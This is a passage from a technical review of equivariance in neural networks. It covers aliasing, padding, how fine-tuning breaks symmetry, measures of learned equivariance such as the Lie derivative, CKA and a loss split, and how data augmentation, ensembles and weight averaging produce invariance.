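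Rotations that don't fit the grid also require a rule for interpolating values between pixels. *EquiVLA* (2026), a robot-control model built for rotations in steps of 45°, assigns each rotated patch of the image to the nearest place on a square grid. This is exact for quarter-turns but introduces error at 45°. In *REViT-v2*, Zaheer, Moon and Park (2026) attribute errors in an untrained network with 45° symmetry to interpolation. Their figures suggest it isn't the only cause, because after the first few layers the mean absolute error was 0.0015 for that network and 0.0013 for one with only quarter-turns and reflections, which need no interpolation.

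### Blurring, filtering and movable grids

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur an image before shrinking it, which removes the detail that the smaller grid can't hold. Zhang applied this to max pooling, so that the layer takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then drops every second value. In the example above, the original row now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 four times, which are still different but much closer than before. With blurring, a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet gave the same label to two random shifts of a photograph up to 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

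Azulay and Weiss consider blurring a partial solution at best. It would be enough in a linear network, but non-linear functions create new fine detail after every blur. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in an image-generating network in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their layers double each map's resolution before applying the non-linear function, so that the map can represent the new detail. They then filter out detail too fine for the original resolution and shrink the map back to it. The researchers also maintained a ten-pixel margin around the image to keep out border effects.

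They scored equivariance in decibels, where each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. The redesign, stronger filters and other changes together raised the score for shifts from about 16 to 63. Adding quarter-turn group convolutions to the redesigned network raised the score for arbitrary rotations only from 13.1 to 17.1, while a version with filters that are the same in every direction reached 40.5. At full image size, that version took about twice as long to train as the network it replaced.

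Another approach is to let the sampling grid move with the image. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), the contents of a feature map determine which positions a subsampling layer keeps. This makes the network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts if pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021), Xu, Kim and colleagues designed subsampling layers that are exactly equivariant to rotations as well. Dropping some of a network's orientations saves computation but causes aliasing among the orientations. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) reports that filtering first improves equivariance and accuracy.

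*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compares filtering with movable grids in an image transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another. With the movable grid, every image kept its label after a whole-pixel shift, but only 94.0% did after a half-pixel shift, compared with 89.8% for the unmodified network and 99.4% for the network with filtering throughout. The filtered network took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the unmodified one, mainly because current graphics processors run the filtering steps inefficiently.

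### Borders and the final layer

At the edge of an image, part of the filter extends past the pixels, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows that this lets a convolutional layer detect absolute position. For example, a filter with weights (0, 0, 1) copies every value in a row of pixels one place to the left. A bright pixel at the left end is lost, but one at the right end stays in the output. The maximum over all positions therefore depends on which end the pixel was at, although taking the maximum was supposed to discard position.

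Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks on images of a red and a green block, labelled only by which block was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. A four-layer network with zero padding scored 99.8% on test images arranged the same way and 8.4% when the heights were swapped. With padding wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both.

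The effect reaches beyond the border because each layer passes it further inward. An 18-layer network could still classify an object's location when the border was 128 pixels away. In a standard 224-pixel image, every pixel is within 112 pixels of the border.

Zero padding is the same on all four sides, so it does not by itself break the quarter-turn symmetry of a square image. But Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding strongly affected how well G-CNNs handled unfamiliar rotations, and they could not explain why.

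Even without strides or borders, convolution is only equivariant to shifts, not invariant, so a later layer has to discard the position of each feature. Many older networks keep the positions by flattening the last feature maps into a list and giving every entry its own weight in the output layer. Suppose the last map has four positions and the weights for "tumour" are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The network then detects a tumour only if the feature is in the first position. If all the training examples had tumours there, nothing in training would have made the four weights equal.

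Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained five standard networks from scratch on objects at one position in the image and tested them on the same objects at other positions. Only one network was consistently accurate on most datasets. Averaging each feature map over all positions before the output layer raised the accuracy of another, VGG16, to about 98%. But ResNet-50 already includes this averaging and still failed, possibly because of its strides.

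### How transfer can remove the guarantee

Engineers can unintentionally break a model's exact symmetry when they adapt it to a new task. The most common change is a new output layer, or head. If the backbone's features are exactly invariant, the output stays invariant with any head. But if engineers attach the head before the pooling step, for instance to give it more detailed features, the output may no longer be invariant. A head with a separate weight for each orientation map can respond differently to a patch and the same patch rotated by a quarter-turn, and a head on flattened maps can also respond to position. The backbone remains equivariant in both cases, so pooling its maps before the head makes the labels invariant again.

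Adapters are small trainable modules that engineers add to a frozen model to avoid retraining all of it. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow matrices B and A to a frozen matrix W, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. The frozen W still satisfies Wg = gW, but the sum does so only if BA does too. In the example of two interchangeable sensors, W has the form [[a, b], [b, a]]. If the adapter learns BA = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the layer becomes [[a + 1, b], [b, a]], which is no longer equivariant. B usually starts at zero, so the model would pass an equivariance test before fine-tuning but could fail it afterwards.

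Jin, Yuan and Tao (2025), in *Magnitude-Modulated Equivariant Adapter for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, show how fine-tuning can break equivariance in models that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Ordinary adapters mix features that rotate differently, such as vectors and scalars, so only the features computed before the first adapter are sure to rotate correctly. Removing the adapters restores the original symmetry, because the frozen weights are unchanged. Jin, Yuan and Tao's adapter rescales each vector by a factor that depends only on the scalars, and they prove that this preserves equivariance. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) also preserves it, by applying LoRA separately to each type of feature.

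Resizing the input changes no weights, but it can break the condition on strides, as the tests with 32 and 33 pixels show. The network of Zaheer and colleagues also requires the width of its maps to be a multiple of seven. It processes them in square windows seven positions wide, and a quarter-turn carries whole windows onto whole windows only at those widths. An image 224 pixels wide gives a first map 56 positions wide, which holds eight windows across. An image 240 pixels wide would give a first map 60 positions wide, which is not a multiple of seven.

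Every layer before the first ill-fitting one remains exactly equivariant. In the PatchCamelyon network of Edixhoven and colleagues, for example, the equivariance error was zero throughout training in every layer before the first stride. Rescaling the images to a size that meets the conditions restores exact equivariance in the rest of the network.

Exporting a G-CNN to ordinary convolutions unties its filters, but the exported model stays equivariant until someone trains it further. During that training, frozen layers remain equivariant, as do ReLU and suitably sized pooling layers. The trained convolutions are no longer guaranteed to be equivariant, and how much symmetry they keep depends on the new data. Converting an ordinary network into an equivariant one is harder. *EquiVLA* had to train its equivariant control module from scratch because constrained layers cannot reuse the weights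 of unconstrained pretrained layers.

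## Measuring learned equivariance

Researchers can't prove that a network with unconstrained layers respects a symmetry, so they have to measure how far it departs from one. They use many measures of this equivariance error, and the choice can reverse a result. In one set of tests, untrained networks were the least invariant of three kinds of network by one measure and the most invariant by another.

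### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measure how a network's output responds to a very small transformation. Write g_t for a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t. Transform the input by g_t, run the network, and undo the transformation on the output:

F(t) = g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x).

If f is equivariant, then f(g_t x) = g_t f(x). Undoing g_t on the output gives back f(x), so F(t) = g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) is the same for every t. The Lie derivative of f at x, written Lf(x), is the rate at which F changes at t = 0. A classifier's output should not change under rotation, so there is nothing to undo, and its Lie derivative is the rate at which the class probabilities change as the image begins to turn.

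For example, take the function f(x) = x₁² + 1.1x₂² of a point in the plane. If the 1.1 were 1, this would be the squared distance from the origin, which is invariant to rotation. As the point rotates anticlockwise, x₁ changes at the rate −x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁, so

Lf(x) = 2x₁(−x₂) + 2.2x₂(x₁) = 0.2x₁x₂.

To get a single number for a network, Gruver and colleagues square the length of the Lie derivative, average it over the data and divide by the number of outputs. They call this the local equivariance error (LEE):

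LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

Suppose the data in the example are points spread evenly around the unit circle. Then x₁x₂ is half the sine of twice the angle, so (x₁x₂)² averages 1/8, and LEE is 0.04 × 1/8 = 0.005.

The software that computes gradients for training can also compute the Lie derivative of a real network. This doesn't require choosing how many pixels to shift an image by, but the result depends on the rule for filling in brightness between pixels.

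In the example, the Lie derivative is zero at (1, 0), but a quarter-turn from there to (0, 1) raises f from 1 to 1.1. The rotation passes through points where the derivative is positive, and the small changes add up to 0.1. If the Lie derivative is zero at every input, no change accumulates and f is invariant to rotation by any angle. Gruver and colleagues prove more generally that zero local error at every input, in every basic direction of the group, implies exact equivariance, provided that continuous movements of this kind can reach every member of the group from the identity.

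Reflections do not meet that condition, since no continuous rotation turns an image into its mirror image. A network that detects only clockwise spirals could have a rotation LEE of zero and still change its output when a technician turns the slide over.

LEE can also miss the effect of large transformations, because it averages over the test images rather than every possible input. If the test photographs are all upright, a low LEE shows that tilting them slightly has little effect, but not what happens when they are upside down. Gruver and colleagues call the measure only a proxy for global equivariance.

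A function with a high LEE can still be symmetric under a smaller group. For example, x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, but its Lie derivative with respect to rotation is 4x₁x₂(x₂² − x₁²), which is mostly nonzero.

### Splitting the error by layer

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to trace the error to particular layers. If a network applies h and then f, the Lie derivative of the whole is

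L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x).

The first term is the error f introduces. The second is the error from h after it passes through f, where df is the matrix of rates at which f's outputs change with its inputs. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for each layer of a deep network.

Suppose the function from the example is the first layer, with output z. If the next layer computes 3z, it triples the error. If it computes ReLU(z − 2), the error disappears, because z lies between 1 and 1.1 on the unit circle, so the ReLU always outputs zero.

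Gruver and colleagues used this method to trace much of the error in convolutional networks to non-linearities. Under shifts, downsampling was the other main source. They also analysed vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. MLP-Mixers combine information from different patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. In both kinds of network, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most error, and the later non-linear layers shared the rest about equally. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotations and other distortions as for shifts, even though convolution has only shift symmetry built in. They conclude that aliasing is the main cause in every case.

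In these breakdowns, the layers' contributions can cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the total error. The split also depends on how the analyst assumes each hidden layer should transform. Suppose a network predicts a force, and its hidden layer contains arrows that turn correctly with the input. If the analyst assumes those arrows should stay fixed, the calculation assigns an error to the layer before them and an equal and opposite error to the layer after them, so the total is still correctly zero.

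### The study of 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues computed Lie derivatives for 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers. More accurate models tended to have lower equivariance error, for rotations and shears (slanting distortions) as well as shifts. Among equally accurate models, they found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and the others, although convolution was designed for shift symmetry and transformers were not.

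Gruver and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the error under shifts. Zhang's blurred pooling reduced it in ResNet-50, but larger models, more training data and better training recipes could reduce it further. One improved recipe relied heavily on blending pairs of training images and pasting pieces of one image into another, which has no obvious connection to equivariance. It is less clear how much more these three factors help than blurred pooling does. Gruver and colleagues say their effect is much greater, but when comparing training recipes for a single architecture, they call the reductions "on par" with those from blurred pooling.

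The study compares existing models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that equivariance makes a model accurate. Gruver and colleagues also compute the error from class probabilities, which barely change when a network is confident, and this may explain part of the trend. With two classes, a small change in the score for one class changes its probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Accurate networks are often confident, so they could have a lower LEE even if their scores were just as sensitive to shifts. Confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the trend was similar when Gruver and colleagues counted how many top labels changed after a ten-pixel shift.

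These findings date from 2022 and concern the networks' final outputs. Later studies applied other measures to the inner layers and found clearer differences between architectures.

### Sampled transformations

The most direct alternative to the Lie derivative is to transform each image and count how often its top label stays the same. Zhang used this measure, called consistency, for whole-pixel shifts. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores any change too small to alter the label, such as a fall in the top label's probability from 95% to 55%. Whole-pixel shifts also miss the aliasing that non-linearities cause. The relative size of a one-pixel shift also varies with image width, from 3% of a 32-pixel image to less than half a percent of a 224-pixel one.

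Karras and colleagues shifted images by fractions of a pixel, which reveals aliasing. However, their measure must be normalized to compare layers of different sizes. Gruver and colleagues found that dividing by the number of values in a layer and dividing by the square root of that number gave radically different accounts of which layers caused the error.

The scale of a network's features can also mislead researchers who follow one network over time. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) tracked error during training as the difference between feature maps, as Edixhoven and colleagues had done. The error fell in a network that locates objects in aerial photographs, whereas it had risen in the last stage of Edixhoven and colleagues' ImageNet classifier. This contrast makes sense because aerial photographs have no natural upright. But the measure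 does not adjust for the size of the features, so a network that halved all its features would halve its error without becoming more equivariant.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant and How Should We Measure This?*, developed a family of measures for any finite group. To measure invariance, they average the network's outputs over all transformed versions of an image and calculate how far each output lies from that average. They apply this either to the class probabilities or to the features just before the output layer. For features, they divide the result by the average distance between those of different images, so the overall scale cancels.

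Kvinge and colleagues used rotations in steps of 45° to compare untrained convolutional networks, the same networks trained on rotated digits, and networks with the symmetry built in. The untrained networks had the least invariant features but by far the most invariant probabilities. This is probably because an untrained network's predictions hardly depend on its input, and a network that gives every image the same probabilities is perfectly invariant, though useless.

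The result also depended on how distance was measured. With Euclidean distance, the features of the built-in networks were more invariant than those of the trained ordinary networks. With cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of features, they were less invariant. The built-in networks still kept the views of a single digit closer together in direction, but Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the ordinary networks spread different digits farther apart, which would give them the better score after the division.

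### Comparing features inside the network

Biscione and Bowers also correct for networks that are insensitive to everything, and their formula is simpler. Let T be the average cosine similarity between the features of an object in one position and those of the same object in another. Let U be the average similarity between two different objects in those positions. Their invariance metric is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

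If a network produces nearly the same features for every image, T and U might both be 0.99. Then I = 0, even though the high T looks like excellent invariance. With T = 0.95 and U = 0.2, I ≈ 0.94.

The metric can still rise without any improvement in T. If T stays at 0.9 while training pushes different objects apart and U falls from 0.5 to 0.2, then I rises from 0.8 to 0.875. When U is close to 1, the denominator is tiny, so small errors in T cause large errors in I. Reporting T and U alongside I is therefore safer.

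Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it depends on the average value of the features, as Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) point out in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.995, even though the two patterns are still opposites. Bruintjes and colleagues instead use correlation, which subtracts each list's average first and gives −1 in both cases. Subtracting the average matters when comparing layers, because their average activations differ.

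Bruintjes and colleagues also allow features to move between channels (the separate feature maps of a layer), as happens in a G-CNN when the image rotates. For each channel of the transformed image, their measure uses the channel of the original image that matches it best after the same transformation. The measure works only for quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts, so it misses errors that arise between pixels. Taking the best match also tends to make layers with many channels look more equivariant, because a good match by chance is more likely.

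The six pretrained networks tested were four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a Mixer. In the early and middle layers, the convolutional networks were more equivariant than the other two to both shifts and quarter-turns. After the final pooling step, the vision transformer was the most equivariant to quarter-turns. This fits the 2022 result, since networks can reach similarly stable outputs in different ways. Six networks are too few to say much about architectures in general.

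*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) distinguishes between a layer's features staying the same when the image moves and changing in a way that preserves the information about position. Lin and colleagues treat the activations at each position as a variable, and look for weighted combinations of positions before and after the transformation that correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is the equivariance score. The invariance score also requires the two sets of weights to be similar, meaning that the information has stayed in the same places.

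Lin and colleagues tested pretrained networks with random combinations of rotations up to 15°, shifts up to 5% of the image and small changes of scale. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, where invariance reached 0.14. In a vision transformer, equivariance began at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and fell to 0.47, while invariance mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. These low scores are compatible with the study of 410 classifiers because Lin and colleagues left out the class token, the extra set of features from which a vision transformer usually computes its label. They therefore measured the features of the image patches rather than the prediction.

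The most recent critique of these measures concerns the assumptions they make about hidden features. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared four networks on sets of points in the plane. Their version of LEE divides the size of the Lie derivative by the size of the features, and it assumes that the features should not change under rotation. They propose an alternative based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of inputs before and after rotation. If rotating the inputs merely rotates or reflects all the features together, those similarities do not change and CKA is 1. In this table, lower numbers mean more equivariance:

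| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotations | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

This version of LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network as the least equivariant and the untrained network as the most. Suppose a feature is an arrow that turns with the input. Its error should be 0, but this version gives it an error of 1 because the arrow's tip moves by the arrow's length per radian. The untrained network scores well because its features are nearly constant.

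The first problem does not affect the study of 410 classifiers, because class probabilities should stay fixed under rotation. The second could affect any measure that does not correct for insensitivity. Schlesinger and colleagues also show that the SEIS equivariance score fails when a rotation mixes channels, as rotations do in steerable networks.

A CKA value below 1 rules out equivariance only if the features should transform by rotations or reflections, and a value of 1 does not prove equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues also report that CKA does not detect aliasing. In one test, skipping positions without first blurring raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62%, but CKA did not reflect the increase.

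### Splitting the loss

None of these numbers measures how much an imperfect symmetry hurts a network's performance. An equivariance error of 0.005 might account for most of the network's mistakes or almost none. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the loss into two parts.

For one input x, they apply many rotations g, run the network on each rotated input and rotate each output back. This gives a set of predictions z_g = g⁻¹f(gx), which would all be equal if the network were equivariant. Let μ be their average and y the correct answer. For squared error,

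average of ‖z_g − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + average of ‖z_g − μ‖².

The equation holds because the differences z_g − μ average to zero, so the cross term in the square vanishes. The first term is the error of the orbit-averaged prediction, which is exactly equivariant. The second term is the variance around that average, which is zero only if the network is equivariant on the inputs tested.

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model predicts 11, 13, 11 and 13 for the four quarter-turns of an input. The squared errors are 1, 9, 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction is 12, which has a squared error of 4, and the variance of the predictions is 1. That variance is due to imperfect symmetry, which therefore accounts for 20% of the loss.

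Classifiers usually train with a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For this loss, Shen and colleagues define the second part as the total loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. This difference is never negative, though it is no longer a variance. If the correct class has probability 0.9 in one orientation and 0.5 in another, the average loss is 0.399. The averaged probability, 0.7, has a loss of 0.357, so imperfect symmetry accounts for about 11% of the total loss.

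On their molecular tasks, Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations per molecule gave a stable estimate once they corrected for the small sample. With a finite group, such as the eight rotations and reflections of a patch, one can use every element. The split assumes that every orientation matters equally and that the correct answer turns with the input, so it suits tissue slides better than road signs.

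Expressing equivariance error as a share of the loss can change the conclusion. Vonessen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that generates protein structures by gradually transforming noise. They measured the variance of its normalised predictions and found the model least equivariant halfway through the process. Shen and colleagues found that, as a share of the loss, the error was largest 90% of the way through, at about 6%. The task gets easier towards the end, so the same variance makes up more of the remaining error.

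The share can mislead for the same reason. It rises if the network gets better at the task while its variance stays constant, and it is zero for a network that gives every image the same class probabilities. Anyone who uses the share should also report both parts of the loss.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually comes with a new output layer, so it is better to compare the features that feed that layer than the predictions, which are not directly comparable. The metric of Biscione and Bowers is the best fit for comparing the backbone before and after fine-tuning, and they used it this way. It needs no output layer, and its score does not improve just because a network becomes insensitive to everything. The test images and transformations should be the same both times, and should include large rotations or shifts if these will occur in use. CKA is less suitable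 because it can be perfect for features that rotate with the image, and a new output layer could use those features to tell orientations apart.

The loss split complements this metric by showing whether a change in the features affects the new task. One can train a linear probe on the frozen backbone and split its loss, then do the same for the fine-tuned model on the same test images. If the variance part grows, fine-tuning has made the predictions depend more on orientation, even if the total loss has fallen.

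Accuracy on transformed images is easier to measure, but it depends on both invariance and skill at the task. Suppose a linear probe correctly labels 70% of patches, whether or not they are rotated. After fine-tuning, the model correctly labels 90% of patches in their usual orientation and 80% of rotated ones. Accuracy on rotated patches has risen by ten points, but rotation now reduces accuracy, whereas before it had no effect.

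Comparing the two accuracies would reveal that gap, but equal accuracies do not prove invariance. A model could classify 90 of 100 patches correctly in each orientation but make its ten mistakes on different patches each time, so 20 predicted labels would change when the slide is rotated.

Low accuracy is ambiguous as well. Biscione and Bowers fine-tuned networks on objects in one position, and some then did poorly when the objects appeared elsewhere. Those networks might never have learned to ignore position, or they might have learned it in pretraining and lost it in fine-tuning. Biscione and Bowers had to measure the features before and after fine-tuning to find out which.

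## How augmentation produces invariance

How data augmentation affects a network's weights is easiest to follow in the layer for two interchangeable sensors. Its free matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] started as the identity. One step of gradient descent on the input (1, 0) with target (0, 0) lowered the top-left entry to 0.9 and broke the symmetry.

Augmentation adds the swapped input, (0, 1), which also has the target (0, 0). On its own, this example would lower only the bottom-right entry. If the program averages the two losses and takes one step of size 0.1, each example contributes half of its gradient:

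[[1, 0], [0, 1]] − 0.1 × ½ × [[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0.95, 0], [0, 0.95]].

The result is 0.95 times the identity, so the layer is still exactly equivariant. No constraint forces the two corners to be equal, but they stay equal because the two examples change them by the same amount.

### The averaged loss

*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) proves a general version of this. The proof starts from the fact that transforming a network's input has the same effect as transforming its weights, if the non-linear functions are equivariant. In the sensor example, swapping the inputs, applying the matrix and swapping the outputs back is the same as applying the matrix [[d, c], [b, a]]. The loss of the original matrix on a swapped example therefore equals the loss of this exchanged matrix on the original example.

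Write R(A) for the loss of a network with weights A on the original data, and gA for the weights after transformation by g. The loss with augmentation is then

R_aug(A) = average of R(gA) over every g in the group.

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix has a loss of ½(a² + c²) and the exchanged matrix has a loss of ½(b² + d²). Their average is ¼(a² + b² + c² + d²), which stays the same if we swap a with d and b with c. The average loss is invariant in this way for any group, because transforming the weights only reorders the terms in the average.

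The augmented loss is therefore symmetric around the equivariant subspace, like a valley or a ridge whose two sides are mirror images. On the line of symmetry, the loss has no slope towards either side, so the gradient points along the line. So if a network's weights start out equivariant, they stay equivariant under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

At equivariant weights, the augmented gradient is the ordinary gradient without the part that points out of the subspace. In the example, the ordinary gradient is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and its equivariant part is half the identity, which again gives 0.95. A constrained network follows the same path if its step size matches. (The tied layer went to 0.9 in its first step because it uses the number a in two corners, which doubled the step.)

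Constrained and augmented training therefore have the same equivariant stationary points (weights at which the gradient is zero).

These results require a loss that does not change when the prediction and the correct answer are transformed together, and an architecture that does not favour any orientation. A square filter meets the second condition for quarter-turns, but an L-shaped one does not, because its rotated copies extend outside the original L.

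### Sampling only some transformations

Most training programs draw one random transformation for each example instead of averaging over the whole group at every step, so only the expected step is symmetric. In the sensor example, drawing (1, 0) twice gives [[0.81, 0], [0, 1]]. After ten steps with six draws of (1, 0) and four of (0, 1), the corners are 0.53 and 0.66. The difference eventually fades here because both corners approach zero, but a larger network may not return to the subspace. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth proved their results for the full average and did not analyse how many samples are enough.

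Unlike evenly weighted random draws, uneven draws do not balance out over time. If the program uses (1, 0) nine times out of ten, the expected first step takes the corners to 0.91 and 0.99, and more sampling will not correct the difference. Using only the 0° and 90° rotations of an image causes a similar problem, because the two rotations do not form a group and their average is not symmetric under quarter-turns.

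Using a smaller but complete group preserves symmetry under that group. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, suggest approximating all three-dimensional rotations by the 60 rotational symmetries of an icosahedron. Their theorem then covers only those 60 rotations.

Large transformations can also be worth leaving out. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive an upper bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. The bound depends on the maximum distance that any transformation moves an input. Small transformations keep the augmented data realistic but let the model retain more information about individual examples. Large ones reduce that information but can make the training data unlike the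 data the model will be used on, so Bouyahia and colleagues favour moderate ones. However, a restricted set of transformations, such as rotations of up to 15°, may not form a group, and averaging over these rotations does not make the loss exactly symmetric.

### Stable and unstable solutions

A stationary point can be stable for a constrained network and unstable for a free one. One example is a network that computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and is trained to output their squared difference, which does not change when the readings are swapped. The training inputs are (1, 1), with target 0, and (1, −1), with target 4.

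Suppose a designer makes the network symmetric by requiring w₁ = w₂. The output for (1, −1) is then always 0, so the best value for both weights is 0. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is 8.

Without the constraint, the weights can differ by a small amount d. If their sum stays at 0, the loss is ½(d² − 4)², or roughly 8 − 4d². Any small difference lowers the loss, so gradient descent enlarges it until the weights reach (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where both outputs are correct. Augmentation does not prevent this, because the network already gives the input (1, −1) and its swapped copy (−1, 1) the same output.

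The free network's weights have left the subspace w₁ = w₂, but its output is still exactly invariant because (x₁ − x₂)² = (x₂ − x₁)². A better choice of constraint would have allowed this solution by letting the inner sum change sign when the readings swap. Distance from a chosen equivariant subspace is therefore not the same as equivariance error.

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth prove that a strict local minimum of the augmented loss that lies in the subspace is also a strict local minimum for the constrained network, but a strict local minimum for the constrained network may not be one for the augmented loss. Near the subspace, movement along it and movement away from it are almost independent. If the loss curves downwards in any outward direction, noise or rounding error is enough to start the weights drifting away from the subspace.

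They tested this on three tasks: classifying small graphs, classifying shifted digits and outlining simple shapes under rotation. They started each network with equivariant weights and ran each experiment 30 times. Even with augmentation, the weights consistently drifted out of the subspace of equivariant weights. On the first two tasks, the drift was several orders of magnitude smaller than without augmentation. On the rotation task, augmentation made much less difference, although the drift was tiny compared with the total movement of the weights. The theory does not explain why that task was different.

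Penalizing the weights' distance from the subspace can make the subspace stable. Nordenfors and Flinth proved in 2025 that, with full augmentation and some conditions on the smoothness of the loss, a strong enough penalty makes the weights converge to the subspace exponentially fast. In their digit experiment, a penalty strength of 1 was enough with augmentation but too weak without it. At a strength of 0.0001, the augmented networks also drifted away from the subspace.

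Augmentation helps the penalty keep the weights symmetric because, at symmetric weights, it removes the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace of symmetric weights. Without augmentation, the penalty has to counteract that part constantly, and the weights can settle some distance from the subspace.

Stability is not always desirable, though. Suppose the penalty in the two-weight example is half its strength times the squared distance from the line w₁ = w₂. Any strength above 16 then makes (0, 0) stable, and a network that starts nearby gets stuck at a useless solution. Nordenfors and Flinth leave open whether some strength could avoid bad minima in the subspace and still lead to good ones.

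### Why an ensemble can be equivariant when its members are not

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Suppose two members of an ensemble for the sensor task have the matrices [[1, 0.4], [0, 0.8]] and [[0.8, 0], [0.4, 1]]. Neither is equivariant, but swapping the two rows and the two columns of either matrix gives the other. Their average is [[0.9, 0.2], [0.2, 0.9]], which is equivariant.

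Under the usual Gaussian initialization, a set of starting weights is exactly as likely as its transformed copy. Full augmentation makes the loss symmetric, so two networks that start as transformed copies of each other remain so throughout training. In an infinite ensemble, every network has a partner for each transformation in the group, so departures from equivariance cancel when the outputs are averaged. If the transformations are sampled at random, partners may see different ones, but each possible training run still has an equally likely transformed counterpart.

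Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, first proved that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained with data augmentation is equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) showed that the networks do not have to be infinitely wide, and extended the proof to gradient descent with random augmentation. The ensemble must still be infinite, and the architecture must not favour an orientation.

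One experiment tested an ensemble of 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on digits with random quarter-turns. On average, the ensemble gave 3.97 of a digit's four orientations the same label as the upright version, counting the upright version itself. For greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was 3.89. The networks had been trained only on digits, so their labels for the photographs were meaningless, but these labels still hardly depended on orientation.

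Another ensemble used filters whose shape changes under a quarter-turn, which violates the condition on the architecture. It scored worse, at 3.91 on digits and 3.66 on photographs, but was still closer to invariance than the theorem gives reason to expect. This ensemble also became more invariant during training, so augmentation may be able to create a symmetric distribution of weights as well as preserve one.

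### Averaging the weights of one network

Training 1,000 networks is rarely practical. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, study a method that needs only one. They train the network until it converges, continue for some more passes through the data, and average the weights saved at the end of each extra pass.

Late in training, the random choice of examples makes the weights fluctuate around a minimum of the loss. If that minimum is in the equivariant subspace, fluctuations away from the subspace tend to cancel when weights from different training steps are averaged. Averaging T sets of weights saved far enough apart to be nearly independent divides the variance of these fluctuations by about T.

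This also improves the network's accuracy, so Huang and colleagues asked whether equivariance improves by more than the overall loss. They derive a lower bound on the ratio of the two improvements for a finite group, very wide networks and long averaging times. For quarter-turns, the bound is at most 4/3, and whether it exceeds 1 depends on how the network's inner features transform.

In practice, the ratio was above 1 for all twelve of their combinations of image dataset and network, ranging from 1.14 to 5.09. For example, averaging the weights of a wide residual network (a type of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 reduced its overall loss from 0.407 to 0.220. The equivariance loss, which measures how far the class probabilities for one orientation differ from those based on the average over all four, fell from 0.083 to 0.009. The share of orientations that received an image's most common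 label rose from 95.4% to 98.9%.

That share can rise because a network becomes more accurate, since correct labels agree with one another, but accuracy cannot explain the whole effect. When Huang and colleagues classified molecules with three sets of rotations, label agreement rose in all nine tests, though accuracy fell in five.

The theory's main weakness is assuming that training converges to an equivariant minimum. The instability result shows that augmentation alone does not guarantee this. If the weights fluctuate around a minimum outside the subspace, averaging will bring them closer to that minimum, which may not be invariant.

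### How quickly networks learn a symmetry

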